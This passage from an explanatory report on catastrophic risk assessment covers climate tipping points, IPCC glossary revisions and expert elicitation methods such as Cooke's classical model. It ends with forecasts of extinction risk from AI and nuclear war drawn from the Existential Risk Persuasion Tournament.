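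That calculation proves little, because the 99% is an assumption, and 99.9% would give 0.5%. It also treats a bad result in any single layer as a catastrophe, but high emissions would kill a quarter of humanity only if several other things also went wrong. Suppose all five layers had to fail, and each had a 1% chance of failing. The probability of catastrophe would then be one in ten billion if the failures were independent, and 1% if they always happened together. The true structure probably lies between these cases, and the proposed research would have to work it out.

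Burgess and colleagues' economic argument has a similar weakness. Its damage estimates mostly describe gradual losses, so they provide little evidence about a cascade. The calculation that taking 15% off a doubled income still leaves people 70% richer is good evidence about the ordinary course of moderate warming.

In a third, friendlier exchange, the disaster researcher Ilan Kelman pointed to decades of earlier work on extreme risks. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agreed in *Reply to Kelman* that they should build on this work and that people's values partly determine which losses count as catastrophic. They added that few earlier studies had considered extinction.

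### The planned IPCC chapter

*Climate Endgame* called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. The IPCC has instead given part of the subject a chapter in the physical-science volume of its Seventh Assessment Report. Chapter 8 will cover abrupt changes, low-likelihood, high-impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points. To prepare for the chapter, the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) held a workshop in Paris in November 2025 and published the participants' recommendations in July 2026. The IPCC has neither reviewed nor endorsed these recommendations.

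The workshop proposed new wording for several terms in the IPCC's glossary.

| Existing term | Existing meaning | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change | A change much faster than is typical of the system's history | A response that accelerates out of proportion to whatever is driving it |
| Tipping point | A critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly | For a "tipping element" or "tipping system": a part of the Earth system that undergoes self-reinforcing changes after crossing a threshold, which are abrupt, irreversible on human timescales, or both |
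| Low-likelihood, high-impact outcome | An outcome whose probability is low or poorly known, but whose impacts could be high | For a "high impact potential" event: an event whose probability is poorly known, but whose impacts would be severe on a regional to global scale |

The third change matters most for risk assessment. Participants thought that "low likelihood" led readers to believe the IPCC had estimated a probability and found it low, when often nobody had been able to estimate one. The new wording removes that false reassurance, but it leaves no obvious name for an event whose probability is known to be low.

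The new definition of abrupt change solves a different problem, which is that records of a system's history are often too short to show its typical rate of change, and "abrupt" can mean days for one system and centuries for another. The tipping definition still needs work because the participants did not settle what "irreversible" or "human timescales" mean.

WCRP and IPCC acknowledge that the available methods are weak. Instruments have monitored the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, only since the 2000s, and satellite records of the ice sheets began in the 1990s. These records are often too short to distinguish a long-term decline from a natural swing. Statistical early-warning methods look for signs that a system is losing stability, but whether they work may depend on the variable and the years chosen. Current Earth system models do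 not represent the interaction between ice sheets and ocean circulation, and they represent abrupt permafrost thaw poorly or not at all.

The workshop recommended using simple models to find the conditions under which a system might tip, then testing whether it still tips in more realistic models. It also advised looking at individual model runs as well as averages. If random variability causes the Atlantic circulation to collapse in three of fifty runs, for instance, the average may show only a modest weakening.

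Participants suggested that the IPCC compare worlds with and without tipping events, such as the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and trace the consequences through storylines shared between its working groups. This would do some of what *Climate Endgame* called for. Assessing the social consequences, however, falls mainly to the impacts authors, who will have much less evidence to work with.

### From temperature to collapse

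The early links in the chain are well supported. More greenhouse gas causes more warming, which causes more dangerous heat, though projections of humidity are less certain than those of temperature. Higher seas also make existing floods more frequent. King and colleagues estimated that a 1 m rise would make today's 100-year flood about 200 times more likely in New York and 1,000 times more likely in Kolkata. Taken literally, this means two such floods a year in New York and ten in Kolkata, unless the cities raise their defences. There is also strong evidence that high temperatures cut crop yields, but how much farmers would lose depends on which crops they switch to and how fast.

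From there the evidence is patchier, because the results depend on what people do. King and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that a 1-in-100-year shock to world food production could become about three times as likely by mid-century. In their plausible worst case for the present day, the prices of the worst-affected grains would treble, but only if governments and markets made the shortage worse. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2010, when Russia banned wheat exports after a heatwave.

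Researchers disagree about whether scarcity contributes to violence. King and colleagues wrote that drought, together with poor governance and other causes, had contributed to the unrest in Syria. Jan Selby and colleagues (2017) examined the same case and found little good evidence for this claim. *Climate Endgame* says only that climate may be a risk factor for conflict, especially where ethnic conflict already exists.

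The claim that many states could fail at once, and that this could kill a quarter of humanity, is conjecture. No physical law excludes it, but nobody has observed such an event or tested a model of one. Some past societies collapsed during changes in climate, but they were mostly small, regional and dependent on local harvests, and Kemp and colleagues advise care in drawing lessons from them. Global trade can now bring grain to a region whose crops have failed, but it can also spread a shortage to countries that had a good harvest. Which effect would be larger at 3 or 4 °C depends on the state of governments and markets at the time, not only on the temperature.

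## Structured elicitation of expert judgement

Nobody has a tested model of several states failing at once, and even ice-sheet models leave out processes that may matter a great deal. An assessor who still needs a number can use expert elicitation, an organised way of asking the people who study the subject. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes it as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as subjective probability distributions.

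The IPCC drew on a structured expert elicitation for its low-confidence range of sea-level rise. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes the exercise in enough detail for readers to follow it from start to finish.

### From choosing experts to revising answers

The organisers begin by choosing the experts. People from a single school of thought will probably share its mistakes, so Bamber and colleagues looked for active researchers of different ages, genders and specialisms, and avoided taking several from one research group. They consider six experts a working minimum and see little gain beyond 20. Of the 31 people they invited, 22 took part in two-day workshops in early 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London.

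The organisers then have to define the quantity exactly, with its unit, dates and baseline. Otherwise, experts may appear to disagree about the world when they have only understood the question differently. Bamber and colleagues asked how snowfall, melting and ice flow would change on the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They specified two temperature paths instead of emissions, so the glaciologists did not have to guess climate sensitivity as well. Warming levelled off in 2100 at 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures on one path and at 5 °C on the other.

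Even so, four experts counted all the ice that would flow off the land, including ice below the flotation level, which does not raise the sea. One of the four later received a large weight, so the team corrected that expert's figures using an ice-sheet model. The team also discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the definitions or the baseline.

Training comes next, because most scientists rarely state probabilities. An expert's 95th percentile is the value they think the quantity has only a 5% chance of exceeding. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of an expert asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. A 5th percentile of zero would formally imply a 1-in-20 chance of a negative number of diseased reefs.

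Training is also meant to reduce overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. Overconfidence is common even in exact sciences, and *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites historical estimates of the speed of light and the mass of the electron as examples. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 elicitations in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* and found that fewer than one-third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

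The order of the questions matters because people tend to anchor on the first value they think of and adjust it too little. An expert who begins with a best guess may then give a range that is too narrow around it. Many organisers therefore ask for a low value, then a high value, then the best guess. Bamber and colleagues followed this order in the sample questions they sent out, asking for the 5th percentile, then the 95th, then the median. Organisers can also ask for less extreme percentiles. *Health Opportunity Costs*, an elicitation about health spending, used 80% ranges because experts are typically less overconfident about these.

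Experts should also write down their reasons. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends this partly as a check on two other biases. Availability bias is giving too much weight to whatever is recent or easy to remember, such as a dramatic ice-shelf collapse. Representativeness bias is generalising too far from one case, such as a fast-moving glacier. Written reasons also show where a disagreement comes from. Of the 22 ice-sheet experts, 18 attributed the recent acceleration of Greenland's ice loss largely or entirely to outside causes such as warming. They were split on West Antarctica, where seven put more weight on natural variability, seven on outside causes, and eight weighed them equally.

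Finally, the experts discuss the question and may revise their answers. In the ice-sheet workshops, they discussed the questions as a group but answered privately, which makes it harder for a senior colleague to pull everyone towards one view. They saw provisional results on the second day, and few changed their answers. Discussion had more effect in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of New Zealand bays in which experts gave wider ranges after a workshop than before it. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow, as experts' ranges usually are.

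### Four ways of reaching one answer

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires most of these steps whichever method an assessor uses. The methods differ mainly in how the experts interact and how their answers are combined into one distribution.

| Method | Contact between experts | How the final answer arises |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous questionnaires in several rounds, with a summary of the group's answers after each | Usually the median of the last round |
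| IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") | Private estimates, then a discussion of the differences, then new private estimates | Usually an equal-weight average of the second estimates |
| Sheffield method | Private judgements, then a meeting led by a facilitator | The group agrees on the distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion might hold |
| Cooke's classical model | Some discussion of the questions, but private answers | An average weighted by each expert's score on test questions |

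Delphi is cheap enough for large panels, and anonymity protects junior members, but the experts have little chance to question each other closely. The Sheffield method gives them much more opportunity to do so. However, Hanea and Nane warn that meetings can suffer from dominating personalities and undue deference to reputation, and a single agreed distribution can hide real disagreement. IDEA, a modified form of Delphi, keeps the discussion but doesn't require agreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate the steps in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

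Only Cooke's model makes testing the experts central. It is also demanding to run, because somebody has to find "seed questions" whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts do not. A good one might ask for a figure in an official report due out the following month. For an earlier ice-sheet exercise, published in 2013, the organisers asked how much mass Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009/10.

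### How Cooke's model sets the weights

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question. These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares actually observed sᵢ. With N seed questions, the calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom and an empty interval adds zero to the sum. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

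An expert could score well on calibration with very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains the true answer and all the experts' percentiles, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If rᵢ is the share of this range that lies in interval i, the information score is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

averaged over the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C falls below a cut-off. With such a cut-off, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

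Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about glaciers. For simplicity, each expert's 5–95% interval covers the same share of the range on every question and is centred within it, with the median at the midpoint. The cut-off for C is 0.01.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | C | Share of range covered | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 50% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 59% |
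| Ben | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.17 | 41% |
| Cara | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 10% | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

Cara's ranges are by far the most informative, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them. She would have received less than 1% of the weight even without the cut-off. In the real ice-sheet panel, calibration scores varied over seven orders of magnitude while information scores stayed within a factor of three, so calibration largely determined the weights there too.

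The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions for the question of interest. If Ana gives a 10% chance of more than 1 m of sea-level rise, Ben 2% and Cara almost none, the weighted average is 6.7%, compared with 4% if the experts had equal weights.

Ten questions are not many for this purpose. If one more answer had fallen just below Ana's 5th percentile instead of just above it, her calibration score would have been 0.24 and her weight 34%. Bamber and colleagues used 16 seed questions and checked how their combined result changed when they dropped each question in turn. The changes were very small compared with the differences between the experts.

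### What the ice-sheet experts expected

Eight of the 22 experts scored above the cut-off of 0.01, six from the Washington workshop and two from the one near London. The other 14 had no influence on the main estimates. Bamber and colleagues could have chosen the cut-off that gave the best combined score, but this would have left only two experts. They preferred to keep both panels represented, although this made the ranges somewhat wider.

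The table gives the combined ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise since 2000.

| Year | Median at 2 °C | 95th percentile at 2 °C | Median at 5 °C | 95th percentile at 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 cm | 27 cm | 12 cm | 38 cm |
| 2100 | 26 cm | 81 cm | 51 cm | 178 cm |
| 2200 | 72 cm | 231 cm | 130 cm | 750 cm |
| 2300 | 120 cm | 426 cm | 225 cm | 988 cm |

In the 5 °C case, total sea-level rise by 2100 has a median of 1.1 m and a 95th percentile of 2.4 m. This total also includes the expansion of warmer seawater, melting mountain glaciers and changes in water stored on land.

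The upper end of the estimates depends partly on whether bad outcomes occur together. If the three ice sheets were independent, the chance of all three exceeding their 95th percentiles would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Bamber and colleagues therefore asked questions of the form "if ice flow exceeds your 95th percentile, what is the chance that melting does too?" Including the answers raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

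Greenland contributes about half of the average sea-level rise by 2100 in the 5 °C case, but in the highest tenth of outcomes West Antarctica contributes about half and Greenland less than a third. Monitoring only the largest average contributor would therefore miss the main source of sea-level rise in the extreme cases.

Bamber and Aspinall's 2013 exercise asked about somewhat different quantities, under warming of about 3.5 °C by 2100. The closest comparison Bamber and colleagues could make excludes the rate at which the ice sheets were already raising sea level in 2000–2010.

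| Exercise | Warming | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5 °C | 10 cm | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2018 | 2 °C | −5 cm | 18 cm | 73 cm |
| 2018 | 5 °C | −1 cm | 43 cm | 170 cm |

The midpoint between the two 2018 cases is also 3.5 °C. Averaging their estimates gives a median of about 30 cm, almost the same as before, but a 95th percentile of about 120 cm, more than 40% higher. The 5th percentile fell from 10 cm to about −3 cm. On this rough comparison, the central estimate barely changed after six years of research, but the experts became much less certain. Bamber and colleagues call this "negative learning" and think it happened because researchers came to understand how complicated the ice sheets are.

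### Probability intervals for tipping points

Sometimes experts know too little to settle on one probability. *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) asked them for a lower and an upper probability instead, and interprets these as betting prices. An expert who answers 10% to 60% would pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the event happens, would sell the same bet for 60 cents or more, and would not bet at prices in between.

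Of the 52 scientists who took part in 2005–2006, 43 gave probabilities. The questionnaire covered seven events, and the main results concern five of them: a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the almost complete melting of Greenland's ice, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of at least half of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions. The experts considered the other two, a dieback of boreal forests and a weakening of the ocean's uptake of carbon, more speculative. They judged the chance that warming by 2200 would trigger each event, even if the change took much longer.

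To counter anchoring and overconfidence, the questionnaire led up to numerical estimates gradually. Experts first said whether they thought the event was more likely to be triggered than not. They next ruled out verbal labels that did not fit their beliefs, and then gave cautious lower and upper limits. Afterwards they saw the group's results and could revise their answers.

The intervals were often very wide, and about a third spanned at least 50 percentage points. Kriegler and colleagues could still combine the answers of the most knowledgeable experts to find a lower limit for the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. With equal weights, it was 10% for warming below 2 °C relative to 2000, 36% for 2 to 4 °C and 69% above 4 °C. They had no good way to score the experts, so they also let each weight vary between zero and twice its equal share, which reduced the lower limits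 to 0, 16% and 56%. The upper limits were close to 100% in nearly every case, so they were almost uninformative.

Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that people worried about tipping points may have been more likely to volunteer, and that naming an event can make it seem more probable. Letting experts set a lower limit of zero partly addressed the second problem, and they did so in 71% of cases for low warming but only 10% for high warming. But some experts declined to give probabilities for events they thought remote, so the combined figures leave out some sceptics. Even allowing for that bias, a lower limit of 56% is hard to reconcile with treating all five events as remote possibilities in a very hot world.

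### Whether performance weights work

The weighting of experts can affect the result more than any other choice in the calculation. Bamber and colleagues described a trial for 3 °C of warming to their experts beforehand. In that trial, equal weights for nine experts gave a 95th percentile of 112 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, while performance weights, which relied on only two of the nine, gave 72 cm. Adding the dependence between processes raised the performance-weighted estimate by only 7 cm.

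Researchers cannot yet check whether performance weights or equal weights give the better estimate of sea level in 2100, so they compare the two on the seed questions, setting the performance weights with some of the questions and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 elicitations from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Cooke developed the model. When they set and tested the weights on the same questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 elicitations. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, performance weights beat equal weights in 26. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.1%.

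In these comparisons, performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, they did worse on the new questions, scoring only about 75% as high as equal weights, but their distributions were twice as informative. That trade-off suits many engineering decisions. It is less clearly suitable for deciding how high to build a sea wall, because a range whose upper end is too low could do much more harm than one that is too wide.

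Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his model, because removing a question gives more weight to experts who did badly on it, and the model must then predict its answer. Leaving out larger groups of questions reduces this problem. In one very large test on the older studies, the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one 74% of the time.

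Performance weights seem worth using for questions that resemble the seed questions. When the upper tail matters most, it would be sensible to also publish the equal-weight result, because the evidence that performance weights improve calibration is weak.

None of these tests shows that the weights work for catastrophes, because they all use performance on one set of seed questions to predict performance on another. Hanea and Nane note that the weights rest on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. They see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Bamber and colleagues assumed that skill would carry over in this way when they used scores from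 ordinary seed questions to weight the experts' judgements of how extremes coincide.

Seed questions also provide very little evidence about tails. With 16 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see an average of only 0.8 answers above their stated 95th percentiles. An expert whose 95th percentiles are exceeded twice as often as they should be still has a 51% chance of seeing at most one such answer. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* objects more broadly that judgements are difficult to calibrate against known data when the process is poorly understood and nobody has observed it.

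The expert has not given any number beyond the 95th percentile. In the ice-sheet study, the analysts spread the last 5% evenly up to the end of the range, which extends only a little beyond the highest value that any expert gave. The distribution for each process therefore stops at a fixed point and cannot have a fat tail, whatever the experts believe about extreme outcomes. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* tried three ways of turning experts' answers about Antarctica into distributions and found that the projections depended considerably on the choice, especially in the tails. Asking for a 99th percentile would help a little, though experts would probably find it even harder to judge.

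### When elicitation adds information

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns that on some topics nobody has the knowledge to make informed predictions. A panel will usually produce numbers anyway. A careful procedure can stop its members from overstating what they know, but it cannot supply the missing knowledge. Glaciologists can judge how ice will respond to warmth because they know the physics and have watched glaciers retreat. It is much less clear who would be an expert on whether world trade would survive several simultaneous harvest failures.

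Morgan also considers purely verbal statements of uncertainty inadequate. Two experts may both call a collapse "unlikely" when one means 30% and the other 1%. He rejects elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, and would use it only when even the best available research will not be enough by the time a decision has to be made.

Elicitation is most useful when experts know something that the models leave out. When Kriegler and colleagues ran their survey, ice-sheet models could not provide a probability that the West Antarctic ice sheet would disintegrate. The experts' concern probably reflected satellite observations of ice shelves breaking up and the glaciers behind them speeding up. Experts can also judge how much to trust a model, or whether two processes are likely to run out of control together.

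Elicitation adds much less when the experts are mostly repeating model results they have all read. Two participants in the tipping-point survey based their answers about El Niño on comparisons of climate models that showed no consistent trend. Anyone who had those comparisons learned little from the two answers. Adding more experts does not solve this problem. If ten equally good experts make errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as accurate as that of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent experts.

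Bamber and colleagues think the high estimates in their ice-sheet elicitation probably reflect recent studies of marine ice-cliff instability and growing evidence of ice loss from Greenland. Robert DeConto, who helped develop the best-known model of ice-cliff collapse, was on the elicitation's Washington panel. The experts' estimates for Antarctica fell between projections with and without ice-cliff collapse, and their median was closer to the projection without it, so they did not simply adopt that model. But the IPCC's low-confidence range drew on both this elicitation and a later version of the model, and the two are not independent. Multiplying them together, as Sherwood and colleagues did with separate lines of evidence on climate sensitivity, would count some of the same research twice.

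Elicited judgements also become outdated. The simulations of Thwaites Glacier that found no runaway cliff collapse this century appeared six years after the workshops. A new panel might therefore give a lower 95th percentile, although research in the six years before the workshops had raised it.

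## Forecasting catastrophes that have never happened

No engineered pandemic or advanced AI system has ever killed most of humanity, but researchers have still asked people how likely such events are. In the most ambitious attempt, experts on these dangers debated forecasters chosen mainly for their accuracy on other subjects.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments, mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

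*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first submitted their own forecasts. The organisers then put them into online groups of either superforecasters or experts, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Participants could revise their forecasts after debating them. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

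The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. They defined extinction as any fall in the world population to below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities by 2100, most of them from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
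|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The institute asked about pandemics in a separate survey afterwards, because its funders worried that a long discussion of engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe was 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. Their median probability of extinction was 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.0018% from natural ones.

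Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median roughly estimates the chance that a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. For AI, this is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so the two groups disagree mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all. For nuclear war, it is 2% and 7%, so they disagree more about whether humanity would survive a nuclear catastrophe than about whether one will happen.

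The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction, including natural disasters such as asteroids, add up to less than 0.5%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The gap may mean that they were allowing for unlisted causes, though the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes combined.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge and superforecasters skill, and that months of discussion would bring them to a shared estimate. *The Extinction Tournament*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that at the end the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

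Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when they didn't risk being embarrassed by the results any time soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

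General outlook seems to have mattered too. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute notes that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, which have little to do with the details of machine learning. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

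Some participants blamed the format. In the comments below the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, and another had wanted calls to explore the disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Better conditions might have changed more minds, but few changed even among the most active participants.

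### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
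|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters were less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on some climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extrapolated the current trend.

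The errors on AI matter for the extinction estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those above because fewer people answered the survey.) A superforecaster who now expects faster progress should therefore raise their estimate of extinction risk. But the gap between the groups would remain large, because they also disagree about what such systems would do.

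The institute also found that people's short-term scores had almost no correlation with their long-run views on any of the risks. More evidence will come in 2030, when the institute will check, among other things, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute has also planned a longitudinal panel that will repeatedly ask experts to predict AI progress, so that errors like these can be found sooner.

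### Scoring forecasts that never resolve

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the usual way. If extinction happens, no one will be left to reward a correct forecast, so a forecaster who cares only about winning should always answer zero. If humanity survives, that is very weak evidence about who was right. The median superforecaster put the chance of humanity surviving AI until 2100 at 99.6%, and the median expert put it at 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. About 112 independent risks with the same forecasts would all have to pass without extinction to favour them by 20 to 1.

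One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for questions about years after 2030. Forecasters predict what other forecasters will say, and the organisers can score that prediction immediately. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong track records into two teams and rewarding each person for being close to the other team's median. In a test on questions that did resolve, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy.

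Rewarding forecasters for matching one another's answers works only under certain conditions. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. Each could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three answering zero is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption fails for human extinction caused by AI, where people still disagreed widely after months of work.

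Reciprocal scoring can also penalize forecasters for knowing more than others, since they score better by leaving out a fact that the other team will miss. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a larger team doesn't help if everyone shares the same misconception.

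In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of superforecasters and experts. People who predicted others' forecasts well, which earned them a high reciprocal score, tended to give lower risks themselves. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. There is reason to be cautious about giving the high scorers more weight. The 0.24% figure comes from only five experts, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better entirely because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

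Another approach is to find early indicators, which are events within a few years that would change estimates of the long-run risk. Useful indicators are hard to find. The participants most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes will do little to settle their dispute.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest choosing indicators with conditional questions. Forecasters estimate the probability of the disaster if the indicator occurs and again if it doesn't. A useful indicator moves the average estimate a long way and also reduces disagreement within each case. The formula, slightly simplified, is

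Evidence ratio = |mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / average spread of the estimates,

where X is the disaster, A is the indicator, and the spread is the standard deviation across forecasters.

In their illustration, the indicator is AI becoming strong at software engineering by 2030, which has a 50% chance. If that happens, explosive economic growth by 2045 has a 45% chance, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 is 20% with that growth and 8% without it. The total risk is then 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8%, or 13.4%. If AI stays weak at software engineering, explosive growth has a 10% chance, the risk is 5% with it and 1% without it, and the total is 1.4%. The initial estimate is the average of the two totals, 7.4%, and in 2030 it would either rise to 13.4% or fall to 1.4%. If the indicator were instead a Boston Red Sox victory in the World Series, the estimate would stay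 at 7.4% whether or not they won.

An indicator also has to be reasonably likely. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of a wider nuclear war, but it probably won't happen, so forecasters learn little by waiting for it. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but barely changes the long-run risk. Karger and colleagues recommend looking for events between these extremes. The conditional probabilities are subjective, so an indicator can look informative just because forecasters share a mistaken theory about what leads to catastrophe.

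### Asking for a percentage or for "1 in X"

Even sincere answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public about extinction. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, their estimates were about a million times lower when it asked for odds of the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage.

People use percentages mostly for ordinary uncertainties such as elections, and the smallest whole-number percentage above zero is 1%. They see long odds such as "1 in 10 million" in lotteries. Someone who believes that extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore answer 1% when asked for a percentage and one in many millions when asked for odds, and neither answer is necessarily their real estimate.

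A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, since many experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If switching to odds lowered the experts' median of 3% by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by a factor of 1,000, both would be near 1 in 300,000, and most of their disagreement would disappear. These factors are hypothetical, and nobody has reported running the experiment on either group.

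Organisers could ask half of a panel for percentages and half for odds, then publish both results. They could also show examples of rare events to help people judge the scale, although the choice of examples can raise or lower their answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend training forecasters to distinguish between probabilities below 1%, a skill they hardly practise on ordinary forecasting questions.

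### A panel of 272 AI experts

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked about smaller catastrophes and a much shorter period. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. For each one within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

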